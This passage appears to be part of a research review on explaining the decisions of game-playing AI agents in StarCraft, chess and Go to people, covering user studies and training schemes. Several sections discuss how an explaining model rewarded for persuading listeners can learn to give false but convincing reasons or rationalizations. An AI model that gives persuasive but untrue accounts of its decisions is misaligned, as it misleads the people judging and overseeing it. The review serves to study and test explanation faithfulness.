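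In separate tests on small battles, the plan was only advice. These plans can cover when ranged units should reposition, but the units often didn't reposition. In 930 decisions, a unit was waiting for its weapon to recharge, with an enemy close by and room to move further away. The unit kept attacking in 794 of these decisions and moved away in only 63. An explanation that quoted the plan for one of these actions could easily be wrong.

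Even when the code enforces a plan, the model's stated reasons for it may be false. GPT-6 might write that it is expanding because the enemy seems passive when it would have expanded anyway. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they also improved other parts of the system between versions, so they can't tell how much the planning helped. They propose running the same system with the planner on and off. That would show whether the plans improve play, but not whether the stated reasons produced the plans.

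### Rewarding explanations that help a listener

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Policy to Language*, trained a language model to write explanations from which a listener can work out what an agent did. One of their tests used StarCraft II combat scenarios. The training loop works as follows:

1. The researchers record an agent's decisions along with the events that led up to each one.
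2. The explaining model receives the events but not the decision, so it can't simply repeat the answer. It writes an explanation of what the agent is likely to do and why.
3. Three other language models act as listeners. They receive the events and the explanation, and give a probability to each possible decision.
4. A reward model learns to predict the listeners' probabilities and to correct some of their errors.
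5. Each sentence of the explanation earns a reward based on how much it raises the probability of the agent's actual decision. There is a further reward at the end if the most likely decision is the right one.
6. Reinforcement learning adjusts the explaining model to earn more reward, and the loop repeats.

In simplified form, if $c$ is the record of events, $a$ the actual decision and $y_i$ the $i$th sentence, the reward for that sentence is

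$$r_i = p(a \mid c, y_1, \ldots, y_i) - p(a \mid c, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

Suppose the agent retreated, and the listener initially gives retreating a probability of 0.25. The first sentence mentions that the unit is badly hurt, which raises the probability to 0.45, so the sentence scores 0.20. The second mentions two enemies nearby, which raises the probability to 0.75, so it scores 0.30. If a third sentence about a weak enemy lowers the probability to 0.65, that sentence scores −0.10.

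GPT-4o identified the StarCraft agent's decision 76.4% of the time when given the finished explanations. Its accuracy was 58.2% with explanations from a model that had only learned from examples, and 64.0% when the listeners' raw probabilities served as the reward. Some explanations stated the decision outright, but hiding those statements lowered the result only to 74.3%. Yang and colleagues report human results only for maths problems, so it's unclear how much these explanations would help a StarCraft player.

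The explaining model learns to predict the agent's decisions and to write an argument that leads to them, without receiving anything from inside the agent. When its prediction is wrong, it may write a convincing argument for something the agent didn't do. As with small decision trees, this seems most likely for the unusual decisions that people want explained.

### When persuasion earns more than the truth

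The reward depends on what the listener concludes, so a false reason can earn as much as a true one, or more. For example, the agent that always attacks six minutes into the game, whatever the size of its army, could truthfully say that six minutes have passed. A listener may find this an odd reason to attack and put the probability of an attack at 0.6. If the agent said instead that its army had reached 18 marines, the listener might put the probability at 0.9. Training would then favour the false reason because it sounds more like something a good player would think.

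This problem is worst when an agent doesn't play like a person, because listeners with ordinary ideas about StarCraft, whether people or language models, will find ordinary reasons more convincing. Rewarding the explaining model for high ratings would be riskier still, since it could get them by making bad decisions look good.

One remedy is to test the listener on situations the explanation didn't cover. In the example, the researchers could ask the listener to predict what the agent does with 18 marines at four minutes and with 10 marines at six minutes. Someone who believed the false reason would get both wrong. A reward based on these predictions would favour the true reason, as long as the researchers found situations where the two reasons lead to different predictions.

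Another approach is to reward an explanation for improving the listener's judgement of the decision. If the agent made a mistake, a good explanation would help the listener recognise it. This requires a reliable way to judge the decision, which is much easier to get in chess than in StarCraft.

*Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) measures how well a listener plays after receiving a description of a strategy. A chess engine works out the best moves in a puzzle and the three strongest replies at each of the opponent's turns. A language model puts this strategy into words, and a listener tries to solve the puzzle with its help. The test also covers replies outside the expected line of play, by trying up to three replies at each of the opponent's turns and continuing with the one the listener handles worst.

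In tests on 100 puzzles with language models as listeners, the descriptions improved play, but usually less than giving the listener the engine's strategy as structured data. Descriptions based only on general concepts, such as forks or king safety, typically helped little. Cui and colleagues warn that a plausible description can leave out an important detail, and that language models are imperfect substitutes for human listeners. They used the scores to compare descriptions, not to train the model that wrote them, but the scores could also serve as a training reward. That reward would favour useful advice about the position, which may differ from the engine's reasons for a move.

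FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, has funded a project on almost exactly this problem. Its page *Grantmaking* lists a grant to Nicholas Tomlin of UC Berkeley for explaining the decisions of superhuman AI systems, with a focus on games such as chess and Go. The project is to use weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model in the hope that the model will learn more than the supervisor could teach directly. The difficulty would be that the supervisor can't reliably tell a deep explanation from an impressive but wrong one. The project does not appear to have published results yet, though they may have come out under another title.

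### Explaining strong chess moves

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) presents QUEEN, the strongest recent example of a player that also writes explanations. QUEEN joins a small language model to the neural network of the chess engine Leela, so the language model can draw on Leela's internal activity at every step of writing.

The researchers first trained the connection between the two on questions about chess positions, such as which pieces can give check or what the board will look like after several moves. They then trained QUEEN on explanations that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for 15,000 positions, after removing explanations with illegal moves or mistakes. Each explanation gives a best move, the play expected to follow, three promising moves and an evaluation.

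QUEEN then improved through a loop similar to the one that corrects action values. For each position, QUEEN suggests three moves and writes an analysis of the position after each. The training program combines these into a new explanation of why one move is best and what is wrong with the others. QUEEN learns to write this improved explanation directly, and the loop starts again. Over seven rounds, its estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2071, and the median Grandmaster on Lichess is rated 2730 in fast games.

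This loop is promising for explaining how an agent's decisions differ from people's, because it produces reasons against particular alternatives. A researcher could use Maia to predict the human move and add it to the moves that QUEEN analyses. The explanation would then cover that move even if QUEEN didn't rate it highly.

Bhaskar and colleagues assess the explanations by QUEEN's playing strength, its success at puzzles and language models' ratings of their coherence. These measures show that QUEEN recommends good moves and writes clearly about them, but not that it chose a move for the reasons it wrote. QUEEN also explains its own moves, which can differ from Leela's.

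Explanations of chess moves can also contain plain errors. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) presents ACT-Eval, which checks how much of an expert's commentary a text covers. It also splits the text into separate claims and checks them with an engine and a program that tracks the board. These checks catch a claim that a knight is under attack when it isn't. If the knight is under attack but had nothing to do with the decision, the claim will pass.

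A system in *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) writes a paragraph about chess moves that suddenly change features such as king safety or pawn structure, and a single clause about routine moves. In StarCraft, this approach could help keep explanations of trivial disagreements short, but a large change in the position doesn't guarantee that the agent and a person disagree about it.

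### Changing the reason to see if the decision changes

A more direct test of faithfulness is to change the factor named in an explanation and see whether the decision changes. TextStarCraft II suits this test because the model receives the game as text. Suppose a model builds photon cannons and gives the enemy's Roach Warren as its reason. Researchers could delete only the Roach Warren from the text and ask for a new decision. They would have to repeat this many times, since the model may choose differently even when the text is the same.

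They should also delete something that the explanation didn't mention, in case any change to the description affects the decision. A further version keeps the description but rewrites the model's analysis to predict peaceful expansion, then lets the model continue to its decision. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Change | Model builds cannons |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Delete the Roach Warren | 30% |
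| Delete a building the explanation didn't mention | 78% |
| Rewrite the analysis to predict peaceful expansion | 76% |

In this case, the explanation correctly cited the Roach Warren as a cause of the decision. If deleting the Roach Warren had left the figure at 80%, the explanation would look like a rationalization. The written analysis had little effect, and the model would probably have made the same choice without it.

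A model can also have two reasons for a decision, each sufficient on its own. If it predicts both Roaches and an air attack, it may build cannons even after the Roach Warren is removed from the description of the game, so researchers would need to remove the reasons together as well as separately. The altered description also has to be consistent, because the model can infer that there is a Roach Warren if the description still lists a group of Roaches.

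Explaining a difference from human play requires a stricter test. Suppose most players would expand in this situation, but the agent builds cannons because it takes the threat of Roaches more seriously. Without the Roach Warren, the agent should expand too, and an imitation model should still predict that people expand. This test rules out reasons that are true but don't explain the disagreement. For example, the agent couldn't have built cannons without minerals, but removing the minerals would also stop people from expanding.

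None of the StarCraft projects described here reports such a test of its model's stated reasons. The test could also be used in training, by rewarding the agent for naming factors that pass it. The agent could then earn as much for a strange but true reason as for a familiar one, because the reward wouldn't depend on convincing a listener. This training would take a lot of computing. GPT-6 typically needed about 28 seconds to write a plan in JEV-Star's full games, so writing 20 plans with a factor and 20 without it, one after another, would take more than 18 minutes.

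## What makes an explanation useful to a person?

A faithful explanation can still be useless to the person who receives it. One of Oregon State's Tug-of-War agents looks two rounds ahead before each purchase. It considers 20 of its own actions and 10 replies to each, which makes 200 predicted situations for the first round alone. This search tree fully captures the agent's reasons for a decision, as Dodge, Anderson and colleagues point out in *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, but hardly anyone could read the whole tree.

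An explanation's usefulness depends on what the person wants to do with it. Researchers test it by asking people to predict the agent's next action, describe how it decides, find flaws in its reasoning, judge when they would let it act for them, or rate how satisfied they are with the explanation.

These measures can give different results. Someone who has noticed that an agent usually attacks the weakest enemy can often predict its next attack without knowing why it does this. Even a person who knows all the agent's reasons may predict badly because she can't add them up in her head. Satisfaction is a poor measure of how well people predict an agent's actions or know its reasons. Amitai and Amir's DISAGREEMENTS videos helped people spot the better agent without making them significantly more satisfied, and Madumal and colleagues' causal explanations improved predictions without significantly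 increasing trust.

### Four ways to explain one agent

The experiment in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* used a small strategy game called 4-Towers, which the researchers wrote because StarCraft offers so many choices that each participant might have focused on different decisions. The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants, and at every decision it must attack the object in one of them. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its allies take damage. After destroying something, it moves to a new map with whatever health it has left.

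The researchers tested two kinds of explanation. Reward bars show the predictions from reward decomposition for six kinds of reward, such as damage to enemy forts. Saliency maps show which objects those predictions depend on. To make one, a program changes a property of an object, such as turning an enemy into a friend or altering its health by 30%, and measures how much the predicted reward changes. The larger the change, the brighter the object appears on the map.

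The 124 participants were students who had never taken an AI course, and most had played real-time strategy games. One group saw reward bars, one saw saliency maps, one saw both and one saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted what the agent would attack, then saw its choice along with any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions. The researchers scored each description, giving 25% for each of four basic ideas it included, such as that the agent tries to maximize its score, and making small adjustments for extra insights and errors.

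Only the group that saw both saliency maps and reward bars described the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). When the researchers combined groups, people who saw reward bars did significantly better than people who didn't (p = 0.012). The advantage for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086). The researchers assigned explanations to whole sessions rather than to individuals, so differences between sessions may have affected these results.

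The reward bars also showed that the agent evaluated the game in a very unhuman way. During training, the agent occasionally made random moves, some of which hit its allies. The trained agent seemed to attack allies only when it had no alternative, but it still expected heavy penalties for doing so. The participant with the highest-scoring description worked out that the agent had come to place a positive value on its own destruction, because living longer would mean doing more damage to allies. Eight people noticed that the agent expected too many of these penalties. All eight had seen reward bars, which is unlikely to be luck because only about half the participants saw them. However, most people who saw the bars missed the problem.

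The predictions were erratic and didn't improve with practice. For four decisions, at least 75% of the people with no explanation predicted correctly, so they hardly needed one. For three others, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. In one of these, people without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. People with both explanations tried to take everything into account. They ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

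When the agent's decisions went against people's intuitions, all four groups predicted them no better than random guessing. In one case, the agent attacked an enemy fort when most people expected it to attack a tank that was threatening an ally. In another, everyone who had seen only reward bars was wrong, while a person who had seen both explanations predicted correctly by reasoning that the agent would choose a target that let it maintain its health. Yet the researchers deducted points from descriptions that said the agent tried to preserve its health, so a correct prediction could rest on a reason they considered mistaken.

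These results are discouraging if we hope that explanations of ordinary decisions will prepare people for strange ones. However, participants predicted each decision before they saw its explanation, whereas a StarCraft player who asks about an odd move has already seen it and wants to understand it. The experiment didn't separately measure whether the explanations helped people understand decisions they had already seen.

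### Showing what the agent expects

Dodge, Anderson and colleagues suspected that people struggled to form a coherent mental model of the 4-Towers agent because the agent had no coherent model of the game. It was model-free, meaning it had learned a value for each action without learning to predict the situations that would follow. Their next agent, which searches two rounds ahead in Tug-of-War, was model-based. One of its neural networks predicts the situation 30 seconds later, another ranks the possible actions, and a third estimates how the game will end.

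Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) compared the two types of explanation in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*. All 22 participants were students who had played real-time strategy games but had no expertise in AI. Half could explore the agent's search tree, while the other half saw only its possible actions and their values, as if the agent were model-free. Both groups watched the same agent make the same decisions.

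The researchers counted statements that used the explanation to say something about the agent's reasoning.

| Statement | Values only | Search tree |
|---|---|---|
| Reads something off the explanation | 7 | 23 |
| Draws a conclusion from it | 9 | 16 |
| Reports a flaw, or finds it confusing | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 20 | 48 |
| People who made at least one | 5 of 11 | 10 of 11 |

The search tree clearly gave people more to talk about, but these counts are weak evidence that they understood the agent better. The researchers counted statements whether or not they were correct, and the third row mixes flaws that people found with complaints about the explanation. A few talkative participants could also have greatly affected the totals. Counting the people who made at least one such statement avoids that problem, but chance alone would produce a difference in that count at least this large about 6%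 of the time.

People in the study used more of the agent's reasoning when they could see more of it. This also doesn't show that model-based agents are easier to understand, because the people who saw only values had an incomplete explanation of an agent that did look ahead. The result is still encouraging for explaining how an agent's play differs from a human's, because a player can compare the agent's predictions with her own. She may agree that an army is heading for the top lane but notice that the agent predicts it will arrive a round later than she expected.

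### A procedure for reviewing an agent

While watching participants use these explanations, the Oregon State researchers realised that people had to invent a method for studying the agent as well as understand it. They adapted the After-Action Review, which the US Army developed in the 1970s for discussing training exercises. The version for AI has seven steps:

1. A facilitator explains the game and how the review will work.
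2. The facilitator explains what the agent is trying to achieve.
3. The reviewer says what should happen in the next few rounds.
4. She watches them and describes what did happen.
5. She says why she thinks it happened, then studies the agent's explanation and says why the agent acted as it did.
6. She says what she would change about its decisions and whether she would let it make such decisions on her behalf.
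7. After going through steps 3 to 6 repeatedly, she reviews what went well, what went badly and what the agent could do differently.

Steps 3 and 6 help compare agents with people because they require the reviewer to commit to an alternative. If she says in step 3 that the agent should save for a pylon, and it then buys Marines, her choice can serve as the foil for a contrastive explanation. She answers before seeing what the agent does, so its choice can't influence hers.

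The researchers first tried the procedure with 11 people. Only one said it didn't help, because they already understood the agent from playing similar games. Others said it kept their thinking organized. People mostly talked about possibilities when asked what should happen next, and about how to play when asked what they would change. Only 5 of 750 remarks were about why something had *not* happened. The researchers didn't ask about this directly, so a review meant to explain how an agent's play differs from a human's should probably add the question, "Why didn't the agent do what you suggested?"

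### Finding the agent's mistakes

*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) tested the procedure with 65 people who had played real-time strategy games but never taken a course in AI or machine learning. The participants watched the model-based agent lose a game of Tug-of-War and looked for problems in its reasoning at two decisions, each with five known bugs. One bug was that the agent predicted it would face two enemy Immortals in the next round, although the enemy had only one building to produce them. Another was that it estimated its chance of winning at above 99% after one purchase and 0.1% after an almost identical one.

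Both groups predicted the agent's action, watched the agent act, said what it had done and then searched the same part of its search tree. The review group also had to say why the agent had acted that way and what they would change. In the results below, recall is the share of the ten bugs that a person found, and precision is the share of that person's reports that identified one of the bugs. Someone who found two bugs in 13 reports would have a recall of 20% and a precision of about 15%.

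| | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 33 | 32 |
| Problems reported, on average | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Precision | 17.9% | 11.6% |

People who report more problems often improve recall but lose precision, because they tend to raise more false alarms. Here both were significantly higher with the review, although precision only just reached significance (p = 0.046). For each of the ten bugs, more people found it in the review group than in the other group. Khanna and colleagues write that people in the review group were almost six times as likely to find any particular bug, but that figure is an odds ratio, which can make a difference in likelihood look larger than it is. The averages in the table suggest they were about three times as likely.

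It's not clear which part of the procedure helped. The review group could label the problems they found, and they had to finish each row of the tree before starting another. They also spent significantly more time on the task. Having to check the tree carefully, row by row, may have helped as much as the questions did. A third group with the same row-by-row rule but no extra questions could settle this. The two groups reported similar mental workloads, so the extra time apparently didn't feel like much of a burden.

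Even with the review, people found fewer than a quarter of the bugs in a two-hour session, though the task was easier than usual in some ways. Khanna and colleagues had exaggerated some bugs because people in pilot sessions rarely noticed them. They had also pruned the tree to five of the 20 actions the agent had considered.

The bugs were contradictions or rule violations, so a careful person could identify them without knowing the best strategy. A strange but legal plan is much harder to judge. The participants also knew that the agent would lose and that their task was to find problems, so they had no reason to look for decisions better than their own. If someone had reported a brilliant move as a problem, it would have counted as a false alarm.

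The Oregon State group wanted people to be able to answer the question, "In what circumstances would you want this AI to make decisions on your behalf?" Finding bugs should help people answer it, but it's a separate skill. Someone who finds a real bug might stop relying on the agent even in situations the bug doesn't affect, while someone who misses the bug might still sensibly keep control whenever a base is in danger. The experiment didn't test whether people relied on the agent at the right times.

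### What commentators and players look for

The way professional StarCraft commentators explain games may suggest what a useful explanation should contain. Penney and colleagues analysed 1,024 explanations by 16 commentators in ten tournament games between people. They sorted each explanation by the question or questions it answered.

| Question | Explanations |
|---|---|
| What is happening? | 595 |
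| What could happen? | 376 |
| How should someone play? | 233 |
| How good was that action? | 112 |
| Why did the player do that? | 27 |
| Why didn't the player do something else? | 6 |

Commentators rarely explained why players acted as they did, possibly because they were short of time. To give a reason, they often had to connect the current action with something earlier while the game kept moving. Instead, they often gave a rule and let the audience work out the reason. One said that when four Protoss units are on the other side of the map, the opposing Zerg player needs more soldiers and therefore fewer workers. The audience could infer from this why the player had stopped building workers.

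An agent could use the same shortcut for its ordinary decisions. But the shortcut fails when the agent departs from human play, because the agent didn't follow the familiar rule. People are also more likely to want an explanation in those cases. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues cite research on other AI systems in which people asked "why" and "why not" especially when a system behaved unexpectedly.

The commentators paid close attention to what each player knew. They could see the whole map, but they switched to a player's limited view 36 times, usually to judge what a scout had found. They also always kept a display of what both players were building on the screen. They looked at performance statistics, such as the value of the units each player had lost, only about once a game.

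Experienced players were less systematic. In the study with a fake AI, Penney and colleagues asked ten pairs of players to write down the most important decisions in a 16-minute replay. The pairs listed 228, and about 85% involved building or fighting. Most pairs considered new bases important, but only one pair recorded all eight in the replay. When the others overlooked a base, they were usually watching soldiers. They missed some bases even 90 seconds into the game, when there were only 13 objects on the map.

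Scouting was even easier to miss. The pairs noted it in the first few minutes but almost stopped noting it once fighting began at about five minutes, although both players kept scouting. Professional commentators on the same game made most of their remarks about scouting after that point. So even with access to the full replay, a viewer may have missed the observation that led to an agent's decision. An explanation should therefore start with what the agent saw and when, because otherwise the viewer may blame the decision on bad strategy.

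Commentators and professional players who analysed AlphaStar compared its play with what people normally do. AlphaStar usually didn't build a wall of buildings to protect the entrance to its base, and one commentator said that very few Protoss players in Europe leave it out. When AlphaStar finally built one in MaNa's third game, MaNa was just as puzzled and complained that he didn't "see any tendencies". Penney and colleagues suggest that this may be because "AlphaStar" was really a team of different agents, so MaNa was trying to form one mental model of several players. An explanation of an agent's style should therefore identify which version it describes.

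The experts also guessed when they didn't know the reason for a decision. When AlphaStar built a wall in the exhibition game, a commentator suggested that it had learned to do this after other versions of itself sneaked in and killed its workers. He may have been right, but he had no access to its training history. AlphaStar had also learned from human games, in which such walls are common, so it may just have been copying people. A viewer who heard only the commentator could find his explanation satisfying even though nobody had checked it.

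### A list of differences or a complete description?

An agent could explain its whole policy, rather than one move at a time, by describing how it differs from a policy the person already knows. For example, it might say that it plays as the person would, except that it waits for 18 marines before attacking. This sounds efficient because it leaves out everything the two policies have in common.

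Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested the idea in a 20 × 20 maze. Participants first memorised how a player called Alice moves. She goes up in one half of the maze and down in the other, and stays put if something blocks her way. They then used decision trees to predict the moves of another agent. A complete tree always ended in an action, such as "left". A contrastive tree gave an action only where the agent differed from Alice. If $\pi$ is the agent's policy, the contrastive explanation for a position $s$ is

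$$e(s) = \begin{cases} \pi(s) & \text{if } \pi(s) \neq \pi_{\text{Alice}}(s) \\ \text{same as Alice} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Small trees had four or five endpoints and large ones had nine or ten. Of the 87 participants, Narayanan and colleagues analysed the 51 who passed the practice questions. Each person made eight predictions, four with each kind of tree.

| Complete tree / contrastive tree | Faster | Felt easier | Correct with complete / contrastive |
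|---|---|---|---|
| Small / small | No significant difference | Complete | 86% / 80% |
| Small / large | Complete | Complete | 83% / 72% |
| Large / large | Complete | No significant difference | 90% / 80% |
| Large / small | No significant difference | No significant difference | 84% / 92% |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant. But the complete tree was always significantly better on either speed or perceived difficulty when it was the same size as the contrastive tree or smaller. A contrastive tree half the size of the complete one did no better on either measure. Almost everyone remembered Alice's rules when tested, so forgetting them probably wasn't the problem. The extra step of working out what Alice would do may have cancelled out the benefit of a shorter explanation.

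In StarCraft, this extra step could be much harder. Alice's policy fits into three short sentences, whereas what a Grandmaster would do depends on the map, the opponent and what the player has scouted. Even an experienced player comparing the agent with herself may not know what she would do in an unfamiliar situation. An explanation that refers to the human choice should therefore state it. "I bought Marines, whereas you would have saved for a pylon" is easier to use than "I departed from your policy here".

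Still, the result isn't a strong argument against contrastive explanations of StarCraft agents. A complete description of AlphaStar's policy would be far too large for anyone to read, while a list of its main differences from human play might fit on a page. Narayanan and colleagues expect contrastive explanations to compare more favourably with complete ones when the complete ones are very large. People were more accurate with the contrastive tree only in the one case where it was much smaller, although that difference in accuracy could easily be chance.

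The task also favoured complete descriptions, because people had to predict what the agent would do. If they had been asked where it differed from Alice, the contrastive tree would have contained the answer, and people with the complete tree would have had to compare the two policies themselves. Neither tree gave reasons for the agent's moves. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the explanation a StarCraft player wants when she asks why an agent bought Marines instead of saving.

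### Testing explanations of unusual moves

None of these experiments measured whether an explanation helps people tell a good unusual move from a bad one. Tug-of-War would be a suitable place to test this. Researchers could collect situations in which the agent and experienced players choose differently, then play out both choices many times to see which is better. Participants would see the agent's choice, with or without an explanation, and decide whether to accept it or replace it with the players' choice.

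Suppose there are 20 such moves, of which ten are better than the human choice and ten are worse. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Explanation | Good moves accepted | Bad moves accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 5 | 11 of 20 |
| Persuasive | 9 | 9 | 10 of 20 |
| Informative | 8 | 3 | 15 of 20 |

The persuasive explanation makes people's decisions slightly worse, although they accept 18 of the agent's moves instead of 11. It would look successful if researchers measured only trust. With the informative explanation, people still accept 11 moves, but they choose much better ones.

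This test would be especially valuable for explanations written by language models, because they can be easier to read and sound more like a confident expert than the bars, maps and trees used in the Oregon State and maze experiments.

If the participant is deciding whether to let the agent play for her, the agent should continue the game after each choice. If she wants to use the move in her own games, people should continue the game instead.

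## Can people learn from decisions no human would make?

Finding a good unusual move in a new situation, with no agent to consult, is harder than judging whether an agent's unusual move is good. If an explanation enables a person to find such a move herself, she must have learned something correct and usable about the game from it.

Whether people learn from an explanation is a strict test of its usefulness, but a poor test of whether it is faithful to how the agent made its decision. A player who hears that AlphaStar builds extra workers to prepare for an early second base may copy the habit and win more games, even though the extra workers sometimes delayed AlphaStar's second base, which casts doubt on the explanation. Learners mostly need a domain-level explanation, which gives a reason the move works for anyone who can play it. How the agent arrived at the move matters less to them.

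### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could detect many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, even though it was trained without human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched the same network for concepts that people don't have.

For each chess position, the network's internal activity is a long list of numbers, $z$. A direction, $v$, gives each of these numbers a weight, and the weighted sum $v \cdot z$ is the position's score in that direction. The method treats a concept as a direction and works roughly as follows:

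1. AlphaZero's search explores many ways to continue from a position. The researchers take the line of play it chose and a clearly worse line that it rejected.
2. They look for a direction that scores higher along the chosen line than along the rejected one, so that $v \cdot z_t^{+} > v \cdot z_t^{-}$ at each step $t$. They favour directions in which most of the weights are zero.
3. They test whether the concept is teachable. An earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero trains on positions that illustrate the concept, and the researchers check whether it then chooses the stronger version's moves in other positions of the same kind.
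4. They test whether the concept is new. They break down the network's activity on AlphaZero's games into basic patterns, do the same for human games, and keep the concept if AlphaZero's patterns reproduce it more accurately.
5. They show positions that illustrate the remaining concepts to grandmasters.

For example, suppose the activity is (0.9, 0.2) after the chosen move and (0.4, 0.2) after the rejected one. Weights of 1 and 0 give scores of 0.9 and 0.4, which separate the two moves. Many other weights would also separate them, but most would be meaningless, which is why the third and fourth steps matter so much.

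Four grandmasters first tried to solve a set of positions, then studied the same positions with the lines AlphaZero chose, and then tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), concludes that machine-guided discovery and teaching are possible at the highest human level.

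That seems right as a claim about what is possible, but four players are too few to show how well the method usually works. There was also no comparison group, so the grandmasters may have improved because they had warmed up or had noticed what sort of move AlphaZero generally plays. A second group could study AlphaZero's lines in randomly chosen positions and then take the same final test. If that group improved as much, the concepts would have added nothing. Answers counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's, which is a reasonable standard in chess, but the test didn't measure whether the players won more games or remembered the ideas a month later.

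Another weakness is that the fourth step compares patterns inside AlphaZero's network, so a concept can pass even if some human player has had the same idea but rarely got to use it.

The grandmasters saw examples of each concept, with no description in words, and had to work out what the examples had in common. This avoids the danger of a fluent but false explanation, and it may suit grandmasters, who have long practice at extracting ideas from positions. A club player would probably learn much less from the same examples. A language model trained to help a listener could try to put each concept into words, but it might easily replace a new idea with a familiar one.

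### Human Go after AlphaGo

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, in March 2016, and other superhuman Go programs followed by the end of 2017. This made Go a natural experiment in learning from machines. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied 5.8 million moves by professional players, taken from the first 60 moves of games played from 1950 to 2021.

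They used KataGo, a superhuman program, to judge every move. If KataGo gives its own best move a 55% chance of winning and the player's move 52%, the player's decision scores 97:

$$\text{quality} = 100\% - (\text{win rate of KataGo's move} - \text{win rate of the human's move})$$

The quality of professional play was comparatively flat for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016.

Shin and colleagues measured a game's novelty by finding the first move that produced a sequence no earlier game in their records contained. The earlier that move came, the more novel the game was. Novel moves should come later as the records grow, and for decades they did, but after 2016 they suddenly came earlier.

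The two changes were connected. The table is calculated from a regression by Shin and colleagues that accounts for differences between players and stages of the game. It shows average move quality, in percentage points, relative to familiar moves played before superhuman programs existed.

| | Before | After | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar moves | 0 | +0.60 | 0.60 |
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 | 1.11 |

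Professionals used to lose about 0.6 points on average when they departed from a known sequence of moves. Afterwards they lost about 0.1. These losses are small for one move, but each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves.

Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether professionals had simply memorized the programs' moves. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and the quality of those moves also rose. The quality of moves 21 to 50 rose too, although 99% of games had left all recorded sequences by move 21 and players could hardly have memorized an answer to each new position. Players also got better at replying when an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred line. The researchers then added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the records and dated them just before AlphaGo's victory, so that moves copied from those games would no longer count as novel.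 The rise in novelty hardly changed.

These checks make pure memorization very unlikely, but partial copying is still possible. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice could still be its second choice, or the first choice of another program that the player had studied. A player could also copy a general habit, such as attacking a corner early, without copying an exact sequence.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes Lanctot, who worked on AlphaGo, as saying that human play improved "due to the creative moves taken by superhuman AI". Shin and colleagues are more cautious, leaving open whether the programs caused the novelty and whether the novelty caused the improvement. There was no comparison group of professionals without Go programs. Still, the programs probably contributed, because human play had barely improved in the previous 66 years.

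Go programs give a recommended move, an estimated chance of winning and a likely continuation, but no reasons, so the players' large improvement seems to have happened without machine-written explanations. But a professional who doesn't understand a recommendation can play her own move instead, see how far the estimate falls, and follow the program's reply until she finds the problem. She then supplies the foil and works out a contrastive explanation by herself. Professionals also discuss these moves with each other, and Shin and colleagues had no data on how any of them studied. Experts with years to practise can therefore probably manage without written explanations, but the Go evidence doesn't show whether explanations would have helped them learn faster or what a weaker player would need.

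### Explaining the choice a person would probably make

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested explanations directly in an experiment outside games, reported in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. The experiment's design is very close to explaining how a StarCraft agent's decisions differ from people's. The researchers asked people to choose the best of seven exercises for a fictional character. One character, Natalie, is 62, retired and not very active, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible.

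The system had four parts. The first chose an exercise with a scoring rule based on an expert's judgements. The second, an imitation model trained on the choices of ordinary people, predicted a likely wrong answer. The third compared the two choices. If $g$ lists how well an exercise suits the character in intensity, goals and preferences, and $w$ holds the expert's weights, the differences are

$$\Delta = w \circ g(\text{AI's choice}) - w \circ g(\text{predicted human choice})$$

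where $\circ$ means multiplying item by item. Positive entries favour the AI's choice and negative ones favour the human's. The last part, GPT-4, turned these differences into sentences. For Natalie, participants read that many people would choose resistance training and that the AI suggested pilates. The explanation conceded that resistance training may build more muscle, then said that pilates does more for flexibility.

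The 628 participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then five more alone. The AI was right on ten of the 14. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the last five questions, adjusted for scores on the first five.

| Help during the middle 14 questions | Correct afterwards, alone |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| AI's choice, with the reasons for it | 39% |
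| AI's choice contrasted with a random exercise | 41% |
| AI's choice contrasted with the person's own answer | 43% |
| AI's choice contrasted with the predicted human answer | 47% |

People who saw the predicted human answer learned significantly more than people who saw only the reasons for the AI's choice (p = 0.02). The difference was eight percentage points, or 0.4 of a question out of five, which is modest but not bad for 14 practice questions. The two groups were about equally accurate while the AI was helping, at 56% and 58%, so a study that measured only assisted decisions would have missed the benefit.

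It's less certain that the benefit came from predicting the human answer. The predicted answer's advantage over a random exercise was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and comparing any two exercises may teach people something. Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise from their list was usually a sensible option. A random action in StarCraft would often be absurd, so a good prediction should matter more there.

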